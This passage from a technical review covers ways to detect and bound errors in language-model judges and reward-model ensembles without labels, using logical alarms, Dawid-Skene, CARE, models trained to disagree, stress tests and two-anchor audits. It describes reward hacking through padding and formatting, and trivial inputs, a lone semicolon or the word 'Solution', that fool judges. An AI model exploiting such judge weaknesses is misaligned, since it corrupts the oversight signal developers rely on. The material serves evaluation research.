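*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) automates this reasoning. The procedure tries every possible number of acceptable responses, here zero to ten, and works out which accuracies are consistent with each judge's totals. If no number lets every judge meet the required accuracy, the alarm goes off. It uses no labels, and it gives no false alarms as long as the questions have right answers.

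The alarm isn't very sensitive. With ten responses and a 50% requirement, it goes off only if the two judges' acceptance counts differ by at least five. If each judge accepts five responses but they accept opposite halves, their totals match and the alarm doesn't go off. Comparing verdicts item by item shows that the judges disagree on every response. Exactly one judge is right about each, so they cannot both be right more than half the time.

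Corrada-Emmanuel extended the method to three possible verdicts in two papers from 2025, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. Both use 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader says which of two language models gave the better answer or declares a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and the panel of researchers who built the benchmark. The majority verdict of other human experts served as the answer key.

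| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Answer key | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Panel correct | 1 of 4 | 9 of 14 | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-4 correct | 2 of 4 | 12 of 14 | 1 of 7 |

The alarm uses only the first two rows. It checks all 351 ways of dividing 25 right answers among the three verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel mistakenly reports that the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above 46%. If the right answers were 6, 16 and 3, the panel could have got 5, 10 and 3 of them right, and GPT-4 could have got 4, 16 and 3. Both graders would then be more than 62% accurate on every verdict.

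The true limit is two thirds, the highest accuracy that both graders could reach on every verdict. A grader cannot be right about a verdict more often than it gave that verdict, and the lower of the two graders' counts for the three verdicts are 4, 10 and 3. For both graders to exceed two thirds on every verdict, there could be at most 5, 14 and 4 right answers of each kind. These add up to 23, but there are 25 right answers. An alarm set at 70% would therefore go off, but one set at 50% would not, even though GPT-4 recognised only one of the seven ties.

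In Corrada-Emmanuel's item-by-item counts, the graders disagreed on nine comparisons, so they made at least nine errors between them, and one of them made at least five. According to the answer key, the panel made 11 errors and GPT-4 made 10.

The alarm cannot identify which judge is wrong. In the example with ten responses, judge 1 could be perfect if nine responses are acceptable, and judge 2 if only two are. The alarm also doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistakes, because their matching verdicts are consistent with every judge being correct.

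The method also assumes that each item has a right answer. MT-Bench's human experts agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. If half of an assistant's users want brief answers and half want detailed ones, two judges could each be right for their own group and still set off the alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore suggests applying the same logic to the people who write an answer key. If two experts disagree on 20% of items and each item has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong on at least 10% of the items.

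The same rule gives only a weak lower bound on the error of reward models. The T5 models' 22% disagreement on summary pairs shows only that at least one of the two models compared is wrong on at least 11% of them. Their measured error on human comparisons is much higher, at about 29%. Totals are even less useful here, because the order of the two responses in a comparison is arbitrary.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

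Statistical methods can estimate each judge's accuracy rather than just bound it, but they need an assumption about how the judges' errors are related. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979, to assess doctors when nobody knew the correct diagnoses. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each judge's error rates from that guess. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the judges that seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that judges err independently for a given right answer.

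The agreement equations that Platanios, Blum and Mitchell introduced in 2014 show why the assumption matters. Suppose judges $i$ and $j$ give yes-or-no verdicts with error rates $e_i$ and $e_j$, and are both wrong at the rate $e_{ij}$. They agree at the rate

$$a_{ij} = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij}.$$

Three judges provide three agreement rates, but there are six unknowns. If the errors are independent, $e_{ij} = e_i e_j$, which leaves three unknowns and gives

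$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

The square root can be positive or negative, so the method also has to assume that the judges are right more often than wrong.

The next table applies this formula to three invented panels. In the first, all errors are independent. In the second, 20% of the items fool all three judges, and each judge errs independently on 10% of the rest. In the third, the same 20% fool only judges 1 and 2, and judge 3 errs independently on 10% of all items.

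| | Independent errors | Some items fool all three | Some items fool judges 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rates | 28%, 28%, 28% | 28%, 28%, 28% | 28%, 28%, 10% |
| Judges 1 and 2 agree | 60% | 86% | 86% |
| Judge 3 agrees with each of the others | 60% | 86% | 68% |
| Estimated error rates | 28%, 28%, 28% | 8%, 8%, 8% | 8%, 8%, 29% |

The formula is exact for the first panel. For the second, it counts agreement on wrong answers as accuracy and underestimates the error by 20 percentage points. About a quarter of that panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong, but a calculation based on the estimated error rates would give a figure below 0.1%. For the third panel, the formula ranks the judges in the wrong order. Judges 1 and 2 share mistakes, so the most accurate judge appears to be the least accurate, and a weighted vote would give it the least weight.

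Zhao and colleagues designed CARE for panels like these, to separate quality from hidden confounders such as length. One version, CARE-SVD, uses how strongly pairs of judges' scores vary together to separate direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. The other, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups that should be independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then uses how the scores of all three groups vary together, which can separate factors that pairs alone leave mixed.

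Zhao and colleagues tested these methods on panels of 11 to 20 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on three sets of preference judgements and one set of online comments that the models had to classify as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-BETTER (preferences) | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
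| SHP (preferences) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize (preferences) | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |

Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote by more than 10 points on one dataset and lost to it by 15 on another. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all four datasets, but CARE-SVD did little better than chance on SHP. A developer with no labels would have trouble knowing which method to trust for a new task.

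CARE-Tensor also reduced the effect of some tricks that fool language-model judges. The majority vote accepted a lone semicolon as a correct answer 44% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. For the single word "Solution", acceptance fell only from 56% to 37%.

CARE's weakest point for reward models is still its usual rule of treating the strongest factor as quality, because that factor may be length. Comparing the factors with visible features can help a developer notice this. In scores for peer reviews of conference papers, one factor that CARE-SVD classed as a confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. But a developer cannot tell from such a correlation whether the longer reviews deserved their higher scores.

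### Training models to disagree

The models in an ensemble sometimes agree only because their training recipe leads them to similar solutions, out of the many that fit the data. Two methods from 2022, DivDis (Lee et al.) and D-BAT (Pagliardini et al.), counter this by training models to match the labelled data while disagreeing on unlabelled data.

D-BAT trains one model in the usual way and then trains a second on the same labels with an extra penalty. If the models give the first of two labels probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ on an unlabelled case, the penalty is

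$$-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)\big].$$

If the first model gives a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second model also gives 0.9 and 0.20 when it gives 0.1. DivDis trains several output layers on one network at the same time and makes their predictions on unlabelled data statistically independent. It then uses a few new labels, ideally on cases where the predictions differ, to choose which output layer to keep.

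Both methods were developed for classifiers, and their tests used images with misleading features. In one D-BAT test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and during training either half was enough to determine the label. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on the digit, which is easier to learn, while D-BAT's second model learned to use the photograph. DivDis was tested on pictures of land birds and water birds, where the background was enough to determine the label during training.

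In the earlier example of quality and length, a recipe that kept the weight on quality below 0.4 made every reward model in the ensemble prefer the poor long answer to the good short one. A penalty for agreeing on that unlabelled pair would push one model's weight on quality above 0.4, and a person could then choose between the two models by judging that one pair. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models instead keep the models fixed and search for responses on which they disagree.

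Training models to disagree on unlabelled cases helps only if some model that fits the labels has the right objective. If people consistently preferred padded answers in the training comparisons, a model that ignored padding would fit the labels worse, and training would rule it out. The unlabelled cases must also include answers in which the features that matter don't always occur together. Even then, a model can avoid the penalty for agreeing by relying on something irrelevant, such as punctuation.

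The final choice depends on the person's judgement. Suppose two models disagree about every response pair the person judges, and the person picks the better response 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. One judgement selects the right model 75% of the time, and the majority of five selects it 90% of the time. But if the person reliably prefers padding, more judgements make the wrong model more likely to win.

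### Stress tests

A stress test changes a response in a way that shouldn't affect its value and checks whether the score changes. If $y'$ is the edited version of $y$ and both have the same true score, the change in an ensemble's average score is

$$\bar r(x,y') - \bar r(x,y) = \big[c(x,y') - c(x,y)\big] + \big[\bar u(x,y') - \bar u(x,y)\big],$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the member-specific errors. Averaging over many members shrinks the second bracket, so what remains is the change in shared error. In the earlier example of padded and plain answers, three closely agreeing members scored the padded answer about one point higher. If a person confirms that the padding adds nothing, that whole point is shared error.

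Afrin and Shihab cite Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), who use controlled edits of this kind to detect reward hacking. The edits are meant to separate score gains that come from better content from those that come from features a policy can exploit. For example, suppose training raises a response's score by 3.0 points. If removing its decorative formatting and repeated phrases cuts the gain to 0.8, those features accounted for the other 2.2 points.

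The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates several such edits for language-model judges. It changes only the layout, paraphrases the response, or makes it longer or shorter while keeping its facts. It also rewrites responses so that the correct verdict changes, because a judge that gave every response the same score would pass all the other tests. *RubricRobustness* focuses on damage that a grader should notice, such as reversing the meaning of statements, removing parts of an answer, or adding irrelevant text.

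Some edits change how good a response is as well as how it looks. A bulleted list may be easier to follow than a paragraph, so a higher score for the list isn't always an error. Someone also has to think of each feature before testing it. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't notice that their policies were leaving numbers out of summaries until they looked at the results of training.

Fixing one bias that a stress test finds can make another worse. Suppose a reward model gives a long, careful answer 2.0 points, a short, confident but wrong answer 1.5, and a short, careful answer 1.2. Best-of-n picks the long answer. If the developer subtracts a point from long answers, that answer drops to 1.0 and best-of-n picks the wrong answer instead.

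*Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this effect in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model, with a length penalty of either 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test would not have detected the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

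The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true scores of those responses, because training against the repaired reward model can lead the policy to produce responses outside the set. The researchers therefore recommend optimising at least two policies against the repaired model and checking their responses for correctness and for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

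### Measuring error with outside anchors

An anchor is a quality signal from outside the ensemble, such as a new human judgement or an exact checker. Subtracting the anchor's score from the ensemble's average gives a measured error, but that measurement includes the anchor's own mistakes. Let $\bar e$ be the ensemble's true error and $\eta_1$ the anchor's error, with variance $\tau^2$. If the two are independent,

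$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e - \eta_1) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) + \tau^2.$$

As with the noisy reference answers for panels of judges, the extra $\tau^2$ looks like shared error, because the same anchor score is subtracted from every member's score. The extra $\tau^2$ doesn't affect how much the members disagree.

Afrin and Shihab remove this bias with a second anchor whose error $\eta_2$ is independent of the other errors. The covariance between the two measured errors is

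$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\; \bar e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e),$$

because only the ensemble's error appears in both measurements. They checked this in a simulation of four members with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, where the true error variance of the average is 0.625.

| Variance of each anchor's error | Estimate with one anchor | Estimate with two anchors |
|---|---|---|
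| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The two-anchor estimate can still be badly wrong if the anchors share the ensemble's mistakes. In the simulation, 0.5 of the 0.625 comes from error that all four members share. If that error were a preference for padding and both anchors had exactly the same preference, it would cancel out of both measurements. The estimate would then be 0.125, which omits the entire shared error. If the anchors shared mistakes with each other but not with the ensemble, the estimate would be too high.

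Two independent anchors are hard to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared a reward model built on Llama with one built on Mistral. The models' rank correlation was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the ensemble's average regret was 4.0 according to one anchor and 7.3 according to the other. An exact checker and a reward model are more likely to make independent errors, but open-ended prompts have no exact checker.

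Afrin and Shihab also used the two-anchor method to derive a guarantee for best-of-n. An auditor takes two responses to each of $m$ prompts and finds the difference between their measured errors, which cancels any offset for the prompt. Each anchor gives its own difference, and half the average product of the two differences estimates the variance of the ensemble's error. To allow for chance, the auditor adds a margin of

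$$C_1C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the largest differences possible with each anchor and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the resulting upper limit is too low.

They applied the guarantee to school mathematics problems, with an exact checker as one anchor and a reward model as the other. They had 80 pairs of responses, set both $C_1$ and $C_2$ to 2, and accepted a 2.5% risk. The margin was therefore 0.61, while the median variance estimate was only 0.017. They calculated bounds for 855 combinations of reward models, scoring rules and numbers of responses. Every bound equalled the largest error that the scoring scale allowed, so the guarantee was valid but did not rule out any possible error.

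Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000. That is more than the roughly 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset, and each pair would need quality scores from both anchors.

Even 100,000 pairs would not make the guarantee informative at these settings. For the best of 32 responses, the main formula includes a term of $\tfrac{2}{3}\log(32/0.025)$, or about 4.8, to allow for rare, large errors. This term doesn't shrink as the auditor collects more pairs, and it already exceeds the maximum possible error of 2. Afrin and Shihab also give a tighter formula, but with a variance of exactly 0.017 it still comes to about 2.9. To get a useful bound, a developer would also need a reason to believe that the ensemble never greatly overrates even a rare response.
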